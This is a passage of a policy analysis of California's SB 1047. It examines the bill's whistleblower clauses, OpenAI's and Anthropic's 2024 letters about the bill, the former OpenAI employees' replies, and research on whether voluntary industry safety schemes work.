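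Surprisingly, the bill left out former employees. It took its basic definition of an employee from the Labor Code, and the groups it added did not include people who had left. The Right to Warn letter had asked for protection for both current and former employees, and OpenAI's exit agreements took effect when someone left. The bill banned "seeking to enforce" terms of employment to stop an employee from going to the Attorney General, so a court might well have decided that a company could not enforce an old contract against a former worker who did so. But Saunders and Kokotajlo had both resigned by then, and neither could have been sure that the clause protected him.

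To be protected, a worker needed "reasonable cause to believe" the information indicated that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. A developer would break the rules, for instance, by releasing a covered model without running the tests in its own protocol.

Reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof, so an engineer who was wrong about what worrying test results meant would still have been protected if the belief was reasonable given the facts available. A general feeling that the company was moving too fast would not have been enough. Kokotajlo told The Markup that "sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong" and sometimes they will be right. He preferred to let someone with the relevant expertise check.

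The bill provided only part of what the letter had asked for. These clauses protected workers who reported to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but not those who went to a newspaper, a member of Congress or an independent research institute. The letter had asked for the public and an expert organisation to be among the recipients. Kokotajlo called the bill a step in the right direction but not enough.

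The bill gave complaints one indirect route to the public. Either official could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that this would serve the public interest and first removed confidential information and anything likely to put public safety at unreasonable risk. This partly answers the worry that whistleblowers would leak trade secrets or instructions for weapons, since a state official would have decided what became public. But a worker might also have reported a serious danger and never seen any public result.

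### Silencing agreements, retaliation and remedies

The bill would have barred a developer from preventing a protected report "through terms and conditions of employment", or by trying to enforce those terms. A confidentiality agreement would have remained valid for most purposes, but the developer could not have used it to stop a worker from talking to either official about critical harm.

California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, had already given workers the right to talk about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. SB 1047 applied a similar protection to a new subject, but it covered disclosures to a much smaller audience.

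SB 1047 would have banned only some uses of an agreement like OpenAI's old exit agreement. If a current employee with vested equity had told the Attorney General that a covered model was dangerous, and OpenAI had responded by threatening to cancel the equity, the company would very probably have violated the bill. The bill would not have helped the same employee if they had criticised the company's safety culture on a podcast, because a podcast audience is not a protected recipient. Non-disparagement agreements would therefore have remained legal, and OpenAI's promise to stop using them would still have been voluntary.

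The section also banned retaliation for a protected report. It banned false or materially misleading statements about a safety and security protocol, but only if they also violated another state law.

A worker who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, for example to halt a dismissal while the case continued. A small drafting error ties this remedy to violations of "this subdivision", which imposes no duties. The drafters presumably meant the preceding subdivision.

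The Attorney General could have sued for damages, court orders and legal costs. The bill also allowed the civil penalty that California's general whistleblower law sets for retaliation, but only if the company's behaviour would also have violated the Labor Code, a condition that matters for workers who report something legal.

### The anonymous internal channel

Developers would also have had to set up a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. This part of the section was in some ways the most generous. A worker needed only a good-faith belief, meaning an honest one, and could use the process to report any of the following:

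- a breach of the bill's safety rules or of any other law
- false or misleading statements about the safety and security protocol
- a failure to tell employees about known risks.

The company would have had to update the person who complained at least once a month on its investigation and response. For anonymous complaints, it would have needed a system that let investigators reply without learning who had complained, which an ordinary telephone hotline does not offer. The company would also have had to keep the records for seven years and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with the officers and directors whose own conduct was not in question. Staff of contractors working on covered models could have used the same process.

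The quarterly rule was a good idea, given how little OpenAI's directors said they knew in 2022 and 2023. A complaint about the chief executive would have reached the board without going through the chief executive. But the company would still have run the process, and the section's explicit ban on retaliation covered only reports to the two state officials. A worker who was fired for complaining internally would have had to rely mostly on existing law.

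The bill presumed that a developer had met its duty to inform the employees concerned if it took either of two approaches. The first was to display a notice in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send it to remote workers. The second was to send all the employees concerned a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledged it.

### What California law already protected

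California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, was broader than SB 1047 in several respects. According to the text on Justia (*CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024), no employer may have a policy that prevents an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law applies to employers in all industries and covers information given to any government agency, whereas SB 1047 applied to AI companies and named two offices.

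Protection is limited mainly by what the employee reports. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1221* (2025), the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute or another legal rule.

Workers who meet that condition get a good deal of help in court. Under the rules described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 947 (Wilk)*, the employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The employer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Smith (2026) adds in *Labor Code 1102.5 California* that employees who win have been able to recover their lawyers' fees since 2021. Since 2024 there has also been a presumption of retaliation,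 which the employer can rebut, if the punishment closely follows the report.

Section 1102.5 probably does not help the workers the Right to Warn signatories had in mind, such as an engineer who thinks a new model is dangerous but legal to release. SB 1047 would have changed this in two ways.

SB 1047 would have made some of the behaviour illegal by requiring developers of covered models to test them and follow a written protocol. Skipping a required test would have violated state law, and Section 1102.5 would have protected an employee who reported it to any government agency or to a manager, even without a whistleblower clause in the bill. The March draft's clause was therefore partly redundant, although it added the duty to notify staff and made the protection explicit for AI companies.

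The really new protection would have been for engineers whose employers had followed every rule. If a company had tested a model as its protocol required and concluded that the risk was acceptable, an engineer with good reason to think the conclusion was wrong would still have been protected in going to the Attorney General. In an analysis of a later AI whistleblower bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the general case for such protection: the models are complex and opaque, and without comprehensive oversight the state depends on experts inside the companies to warn it.

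But this engineer would have had weaker remedies. The civil penalty applied only to retaliation that would also violate the Labor Code, and section 1102.5 does not seem to cover a report about something legal. SB 1047 also set no burden of proof of its own, so it is unclear whether the employee-friendly rules would have applied. The engineer could still have asked for an injunction, and the Attorney General could have sued for damages.

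A commentary in the National Law Review concluded that the bill took "notable steps" towards the letter's demands and offered "a measure of legal protection". That seems about right, especially the suggestion that the protection was limited.

### Would the bill have caught the India test?

Kokotajlo told The Markup he believed that SB 1047, had it been in force in 2022, would have either prevented Microsoft's unapproved test of an OpenAI model in India or led an employee to report it promptly. Microsoft reportedly confirmed much later that the model was GPT-4, and his claim does not hold for a model of that size.

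GPT-4 was too small to be a covered model. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26. The committee's analysis put the most advanced models of mid-2024 at roughly a tenth of the threshold. These figures are rough, but the true figure for GPT-4 would have to be five times the estimate to reach the threshold. Even if Microsoft had fine-tuned the model for Bing, the result would not have been covered, because fine-tuning counted only if the original was a covered model.

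The bill would therefore not have required OpenAI to write a protocol for GPT-4, test it for critical harm or assess it before thousands of people in India used it. Nor would it have forbidden the test in India.

The final bill let workers report the danger of any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model", which would include GPT-4. This wording seems to strengthen Kokotajlo's argument, but the duty not to silence or punish workers fell only on developers of covered models and their contractors. An employee of a company that had already trained a covered model could therefore have reported one of its smaller models. These clauses did not protect employees of companies that had trained only smaller models, and those companies had no duty to run an anonymous reporting channel.

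OpenAI was almost certainly such a company in 2022. In June 2024 the committee's staff still believed that no existing model had used more than about a tenth of the threshold. If they were right, the whistleblower clauses would not have applied to any company at that time.

The bill's definitions created a further problem, because they limited critical harm to harm that "a covered model or covered model derivative" causes or materially enables. Under a literal reading, a smaller model could hardly ever pose a risk of critical harm, so the words extending protection to smaller models would have almost no effect. A court would probably have tried to avoid that result, since the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, but an employer's lawyers could still have argued for the literal reading.

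Even with a generous court and an employer bound by the bill, a worker would have found it hard to get protection for reporting the India test, because the worker would have needed reasonable cause to believe that GPT-4 threatened mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The complaints from India were about the chatbot's strange behaviour, and the committee's staff considered it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Kokotajlo was alarmed that Microsoft had apparently skipped a safety review, but the bill did not require one for a model below the threshold. Section 1102.5 would not have helped much either, because breaking a company's internal procedure is not normally against the law.

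Kokotajlo's claim is much stronger for a larger model. The bill was mainly about models above its threshold, which Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, expected to appear soon. The bill required developers to carry out their protocols as written. Suppose OpenAI had trained such a model, and its protocol required the joint safety board with Microsoft to approve any public test. If OpenAI then let Microsoft offer the model to a few thousand people without approval, it would have broken state law, even if nobody was harmed and the model turned out to be safe.

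An OpenAI employee who heard about the missing approval could then have told the Attorney General. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the account, but would not have needed to see the paperwork. Someone in Kokotajlo's position, who had learned of it from others, might therefore have qualified. It is less certain that a Microsoft employee would have, because the clauses covered Microsoft only if it had trained a covered model itself or counted as OpenAI's contractor.

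The result would have depended heavily on OpenAI's written protocol. If it did not mention the board, going ahead without the board's approval would not have broken it. And without injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could not have sought the bill's large fines, only a court order and similar remedies. But an employee's report might have been the only way for the state to find out in time. The bill's 72-hour reporting rule covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which a missed approval might not do, and outside audits were only annual.

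## August 2024: OpenAI's opposition and the former employees' answers

OpenAI took no public position on SB 1047 for the bill's first six months, though it belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that a company spokeswoman opposed the bill in the New York Times on 14 August 2024. A week later OpenAI sent Wiener a formal letter of opposition, and Saunders and Kokotajlo answered it the next day. They were right that Congress would not soon pass a comparable law, but they had less support for their accusation that OpenAI was arguing in bad faith.

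### Kwon's letter

OpenAI (2024) addressed its letter of 21 August to Wiener and sent copies to the governor and the members of the Assembly. Jason Kwon signed it as chief strategy officer. He had also signed the separation letter that put departing employees' equity at risk.

Kwon argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He considered the weapons risks that SB 1047 addressed to be matters of national security, which he said federal bodies were equipped to handle. He named the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. He could have added that much of what these agencies know is secret, so a state lawyer might not be able to tell how alarming a company's test results were.

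Kwon also pointed out that few people have this expertise. He thought that if California and other states each hired some of them to oversee AI companies, the states would spread this expertise thinner and leave the country with a more fragmented defence against the worst risks.

Kwon's other objection to state action was that it might produce a "patchwork of state laws." A developer offers the same model nationwide, so if California required one set of tests and New York another, the developer would have to run both, even if the second set added nothing to safety. The federal government also negotiates with other countries, and Kwon listed the international declarations on AI safety that the Biden administration had joined. He thought decisions about open and closed models were tied to export controls and investment rules, which states do not run.

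Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead California's engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state for better opportunities. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and had written to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

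Only eight of California's 52 members of the House had signed a letter against the bill, according to *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024). They argued that it was too early to require standardised safety evaluations because federal agencies were still working out how to do them. They also objected that the bill concentrated on disasters and largely ignored harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes. The August amendments did not persuade them. In a further letter on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic construction.

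Kwon supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially its focus on developing and releasing frontier systems safely. He endorsed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and three bills in Congress: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act. He also saw a role for states in dealing with biased hiring and deepfakes, and in building data centres and power plants.

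He did not mention whistleblowers, a subject on which the other large companies had also said little.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered in a press release the same day. He said OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision" of the bill and had instead argued that Congress should deal with the issue, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress would ideally do so but doubted that it would.

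Wiener's claim that Kwon criticised no provision of the bill is mostly fair but too strong. Kwon objected that the bill addressed weapons risks through safety and security protocols and then had state bodies, including the Attorney General's office and the new Board of Frontier Models, enforce compliance. But he never argued that any duty on developers was unworkable or unwise. He did not complain about the tests, the shutdown capability, the annual audits or the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and he proposed no amendments.

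According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon's letter contains no such acknowledgement. Kwon expressed support for the intent behind some provisions, which is a much weaker statement and one that politicians often make about bills they oppose.

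Kwon had a reasonable point about expertise, because the Attorney General lost a source of specialist advice when Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division. But this also weakened Kwon's claim that California would compete with Washington for scarce experts, since the state would now need fewer of them. The companies would have done most of the technical work by testing their models and writing their own protocols. Anthropic also suggested in its August letter to Newsom that California could use the guidance on national security risks that the federal AI Safety Institute was likely to publish.

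Wiener responded that the bill would improve national security by making companies test their products thoroughly. He also noted that California had passed its own data privacy law after Congress failed to act. If the state had followed OpenAI's reasoning then, he said, Californians would have had no protection for their data.

### Whether federal law was a real alternative

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo objected that the federal efforts OpenAI cited did not protect whistleblowers and did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

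Kwon's descriptions of the three bills support the former employees' argument. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to resources for AI research, and the education bill would train workers and teach students about AI tools. These may all be good ideas, but as he described them, none of the bills would require a company to test a dangerous model or hold it back.

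The executive order is a better example for OpenAI. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, noted that SB 1047 took its computing threshold from the order, which required reporting and red-team testing for models above that threshold. In red-team testing, testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Federal officials would therefore have learned something about the same class of models. But a duty to report a worrying test result does not prevent a company from releasing the model.

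Kwon also did not clearly distinguish the executive order from OpenAI's own voluntary commitments. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the order and that the order included a series of voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came first, in July 2023, as Kwon had correctly explained earlier in the letter.

The order's greater weakness was that a new president could cancel it. Six days before Kwon's letter, Lovely had reported that Republicans were promising to reverse the order and block meaningful federal legislation. Kwon could not have known who would win the election, but he was asking California to rely on a policy that one of the two main parties had promised to end. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

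Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that California could not wait for Congress, which had "explicitly said" that it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. This exaggerates their evidence, an article about Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House. Fox News reported Scalise's complaint that the Senate's approach would impede the industry, and quoted a source who thought it clear that Republican members would not support new agencies. This showed opposition from only one party in one chamber, but the majority leader largely decides which bills the House votes on, so Scalise's opposition was a serious obstacle. Axios (2024) had concluded in June that partisan disagreement would probably make major AI legislation difficult to pass.

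The former employees were right about Congress, which over the next two years passed no law requiring frontier developers to do what SB 1047 would have required. In 2025 some Republicans tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. House leaders then looked for a way to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, StateScoop reported. That also failed, and Trump turned to an executive order against state AI rules.

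Saunders and Kokotajlo added that if Congress ever did act, it could override California's law. They were right, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one, a principle called preemption. This made SB 1047 less risky to pass, since Congress could later replace it with a single national standard. But Congress can also override state laws without putting any safety rules in their place, a possibility that the two had not discussed and that came up in 2025.

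In hindsight, Kwon's concern about a patchwork of state laws looks more justified than his faith in federal regulation. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier AI safety, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office. The burden on developers depends on how much the laws differ, and it is small if one written safety plan satisfies all three states.

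In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) suggested a way to limit the problem. It asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then follow one set of rules in several places, and California could still have a law for companies that had signed nothing. Kwon could have proposed something like this in 2024, at least for federal agreements, but he opposed the bill outright.

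Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to add duties to SB 53, the state's 2025 law. That request is hard to reconcile with Kwon's view that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. But it followed a serious incident with OpenAI's own models, so the company may have changed its mind for good reasons.

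### Promises the companies had already made

Saunders and Kokotajlo's third answer was that OpenAI had already agreed, at the White House and in Seoul, to most of what the bill required. They thought the main difference was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping their promises and would face consequences if they broke them.

Like Wiener's similar claim, this was right about testing and safety plans but not about audits or incident deadlines. Kwon wrote in his letter that the White House commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices, which makes it hard to argue that similar duties would have crippled the company. Kwon did not argue this, and he did not connect his warning about innovation to any particular duty.

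In its July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic gave a much better reason to distinguish a promise from a law. It had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan much like the protocol in SB 1047, but found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch (Anthropic, 2024). A company can fix an unclear passage in a voluntary plan, but if the plan is legally binding, the state might sue over that passage, and the company may protect itself by promising less next time.

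This is a drawback of turning promises into law, and Saunders and Kokotajlo did not discuss it. The August limits on fines reduced it, and companies still had a reason to write a good protocol because one could have helped them in court after a disaster.

Anthropic largely agreed with Saunders and Kokotajlo that promises were not enough. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that some companies still had no safety plan and that others had been vague about theirs. It added that nothing prevented a company from misleading people about its plan or its test results, and that the public and lawmakers had no way to check. Anthropic credited OpenAI, among others, with having a plan, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI followed it, which was Saunders and Kokotajlo's complaint.

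### Would companies and engineers leave?

Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of a mass exodus "contrived". They wrote that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the company was based. Wiener made the same point and called the threat to leave a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024).

This is a good answer to the idea that companies would move their headquarters. If OpenAI had moved to Texas and continued to offer ChatGPT to Californians, it would have had the same duties, plus the cost of moving. It is only a partial answer to Lofgren, who had also warned that companies might keep their models out of California, which would have let them escape the bill. But Lovely described California as the world's fifth-largest economy, and a company that had spent over $100 million training a model would have given up many customers by leaving the state's market.

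Kwon's claim about engineers and entrepreneurs is harder to test. An engineer has little reason to leave if the employer stays. Founders of small start-ups would also have had little reason to leave, because the bill's dollar thresholds exempted them. Some might have worried, though, that California would later pass a stricter law.

Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed to Europe as a precedent. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it claimed to be the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the code of practice under the Act, PYMNTS reported. This makes a later warning about departures less believable, but the comparison is imperfect because Altman was talking about a draft that European legislators changed before it became law.

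OpenAI's property deals do not suggest that it was preparing to leave California. Hoodline (2025) counted nearly 800,000 square feet of OpenAI offices in San Francisco's Mission Bay, including an expansion of 315,000 square feet in 2024, the year of Kwon's letter. Elon Musk, who had shown he was willing to leave the state by threatening to move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, still came out in favour of SB 1047 on 26 August. He called it a "tough call", as Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* reported, but thought California should probably pass the bill.

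Kokotajlo had told Lovely that if SB 1047 passed, the damage to AI progress that critics predicted would not appear. The veto meant that nobody could test this prediction. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI was asking to strengthen it that August. But SB 53 is a lighter law, so companies' willingness to accept it is only modest evidence about what SB 1047 would have done.

### Altman's calls for regulation

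Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused Altman of inconsistency. They wrote that their former boss had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it now that legislators were proposing some.

One of their two examples is poor. They quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation" and linked to Musk's 2024 legal complaint against the company. The quote comes from an email that Altman sent Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. They did not mention the date, so a reader would probably take the quote for a recent public promise.

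The other example was Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023, when he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. This went further than SB 1047 in one respect, since the bill did not require a licence. But Altman was asking for federal regulation, and someone who wants a national licensing agency can oppose a state bill without contradicting himself.

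Altman had also called for an international agency to oversee safety tests, much as regulators do for aircraft, in remarks quoted by Windows Central. He preferred this to detailed legislation because, he said, rules written into law would be wrong within 12 months. Wiener's bill partly avoided that problem, since companies would write and update their own protocols. Kwon did not use Altman's argument in his letter.

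In reply to Saunders and Kokotajlo, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047". In the reports by Crouse, Digital Trends and Windows Central, the spokesperson does not say what the two men got wrong. OpenAI may have objected to the sentence accusing it of opposing even "extremely light-touch requirements", since Kwon had objected to state enforcement without criticising the requirements themselves. But Saunders and Kokotajlo did present Kwon's federal argument, and spent two of their four answers on it.

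The former employees would have had a stronger charge if they had compared Altman's 2023 testimony with the three bills that Kwon endorsed. Altman had asked for a licensing agency, mandatory safety standards and compulsory audits, and Kwon did not describe any of the bills as creating these. If OpenAI still wanted them, a letter about the need for federal regulation was an obvious place to repeat the request. Kwon wrote only that OpenAI would keep working towards "a clear set of AI policies".

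What OpenAI supported therefore differed from what it said it wanted, but that does not prove bad faith. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the federal proposals were no substitute for SB 1047 "and OpenAI knows as much", but they offered no memo or conversation to show what executives privately believed. Kwon may sincerely have thought that a weak federal system that could be strengthened later was better than a stronger state one.

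### Anthropic's amendments and the two men's reservations

Anthropic was in much the same business as OpenAI and would have had the same duties under the bill. It also thought that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle risks to national security. But it feared that Congress would not act in time, so it tried to change SB 1047.

In its July letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to seek large penalties from a company whose safety plan was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that best practice in AI safety was still a research problem and that officials might well require the wrong things.

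Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what was in it. If a weakness in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. It argued that nobody blames the laptop's manufacturer, which cannot stop the attack, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

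Wiener accepted some of the requests on 15 August:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to publish and follow a plan, honesty about it, and the prevention of imminent catastrophe | Main fines only after harm or in case of imminent danger; court orders still available for any breach |
| Let courts weigh the quality of the plan when they judge whether a developer took reasonable care | Accepted |
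| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Accepted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected; the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Rejected |
| Protect only employees who report false statements about a plan or failure to follow it | Rejected |

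The final bill seems to have been more lenient on fines than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a company that lied about its safety plan or failed to carry it out, even before any harm occurred, but the final bill reserved the main fines for cases of harm or imminent danger.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter to Wiener. He described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had suggested. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he said had been slow to deal with its unnecessary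 burdens.

Anthropic's approval was qualified and fell just short of an endorsement. Saunders and Kokotajlo made it sound slightly firmer by quoting Anthropic as concluding that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Amodei had written that it "likely" did so, for "companies like ours". Their contrast between the two companies was also a little unfair to OpenAI, since Kwon had thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement and OpenAI may have raised specific objections in private. But unlike Kwon, Anthropic publicly told legislators which clauses it disliked and how to fix them.

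A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed to broadly support SB 1047 and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not say which.

Anthropic's request about whistleblowers is a likely candidate. Anthropic thought the protections were too broad and could lead to "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters with little connection to catastrophe. It also wanted to remove the clauses on contractors, which it said seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. But its proposal would have removed the bill's protection for people who reported a dangerous model when its developer had broken no rule. Saunders and Kokotajlo had complained in the Right to Warn letter that such reports were unprotected.

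In their August letter, the former employees partly answered the worry about leaks by praising the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials. A day earlier, Amodei had written to Newsom that he still considered the whistleblower clauses too expansive and open to abuse.

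## August 2024: whether OpenAI's conduct was a good reason for binding rules

Even if Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about everything OpenAI did, SB 1047 could still have been a bad law. Using the incidents to justify the bill requires arguing that a company's record of broken or weak safety promises is a reason to replace promises with law. That argument gives good support for protecting workers who report dangers and for making companies follow their own safety plans. It gives much less support for the bill's ban on risky releases, and none for duties such as being able to shut a model down.

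### The premises

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the two men listed the incidents and then praised the bill, leaving readers to fill in much of the reasoning. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI promised to develop and release its models safely. (Factual)
2. It broke or weakened some of its promises. (Factual)
3. Outsiders could not see this, because OpenAI silenced its staff. (Factual)
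4. Commercial pressure to cut corners will grow as models become more capable. (Prediction)
5. The same kind of failure will do far more damage once models are dangerous. (Prediction)
6. The public should not have to accept that risk on a company's word. (Value judgment)
7. Publication, protected reporting and penalties would make companies keep their promises better than goodwill and bad press do. (Prediction)

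The conclusion is that the law should require all three.

The letter's premise that OpenAI broke promises is weaker than it looks, mainly because of the dates. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 and launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI did not sign the White House commitments until July 2023 or the Seoul commitments until May 2024, so it could not have broken them in either episode. The allegation that the India test lacked approval is still relevant, because SB 1047 would have given legal force to internal procedures of this kind, but it is different from an allegation that OpenAI broke a promise to the government.

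Altman's public statements do not help much either. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress who wrote to him about the insiders' warnings, quoted his view that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release and publishing the results. He was describing rules he wanted for the industry, not quite promising what OpenAI would do.

Of OpenAI's signed promises, its White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" most closely matches a complaint, because Leike resigned saying that safety had lost out to products. Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found no adequate public evidence that OpenAI had kept this commitment. OpenAI missed five of the 30 points, including this one. But they found such evidence for only two of the 16 companies,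 Google and Inflection, and OpenAI did get the point for advancing AI safety research, which is closer to what Leike's team did.

The exit agreements are solid evidence that OpenAI silenced people who left. They explain only part of the secrecy, since current staff also had confidentiality duties and no law made the company disclose much. Platformer warned in June that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, because Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was about the India test. There may have been little more to tell, or the people who knew more may not have been free to say so. Outsiders could not tell which, and it would be a mistake to count missing allegations as evidence against OpenAI.

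Saunders and Kokotajlo described companies racing to build AGI, but did not say outright that commercial pressure would grow. The Right to Warn signatories had written of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) highlighted. Lovely reported that Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had called corporate incentives "horrendously warped, including ours". A richer company has more reason to be careful because it has more to lose from a disaster. But it can lose only what it owns, and the harm to everyone else from a catastrophe with mass casualties could far exceed that.

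The two men wrote that the public should be involved in decisions about high-risk AI systems. This is a value judgment, though it is easy to overlook because it sounds uncontroversial. Someone could accept every fact in the letter and still prefer to leave those decisions to the companies, either because they think catastrophe is very unlikely or because they care more about the benefits that slower progress would delay.

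### When voluntary schemes fail

There was little direct evidence on whether promises or laws work better for AI. Even in 2025, Wang and her colleagues thought most of the policies were too new to compare. The chemical industry has a longer record on this question.

American chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required every member to adopt it. The scheme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for cutting pollution and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

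King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved no faster than they had before the scheme, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. Members improved significantly more slowly than non-members in some statistical tests, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the scheme did not help than that it did harm.

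King and Lenox thought the scheme had helped poor performers hide, since outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful company from a careless one. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

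The Seoul commitments looked a lot like Responsible Care, since companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalties for breaking them. Frontier AI had few companies, as nuclear power did, but they competed hard, and no regulator could shut anything down.

The evidence from the chemical industry is mixed, however. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and finds that Responsible Care reduced accidents, after accounting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Accidents damage a company's own plant and injure its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, so voluntary codes may work better when failure harms the company itself. Some AI disasters, such as the theft of a model, would harm the company that built it, but a biological attack would mostly harm other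 people.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. Their finding about compliance history is the best scholarly support for judging a company's promise by its record, and so for treating OpenAI's conduct as relevant.

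Research on whistleblowing supports a different part of the argument. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that trade secrets can hide what outsiders need to know about AI, and that whistleblowing has worked well where companies know much more than anyone else. But insiders often keep quiet, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives two common reasons: loyalty to colleagues and fear of retaliation.

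That fear is reasonable. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57% and 67% faced retaliation. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% eventually took it outside. These findings fit the design of SB 1047, which offered both an internal channel and a route to state officials.

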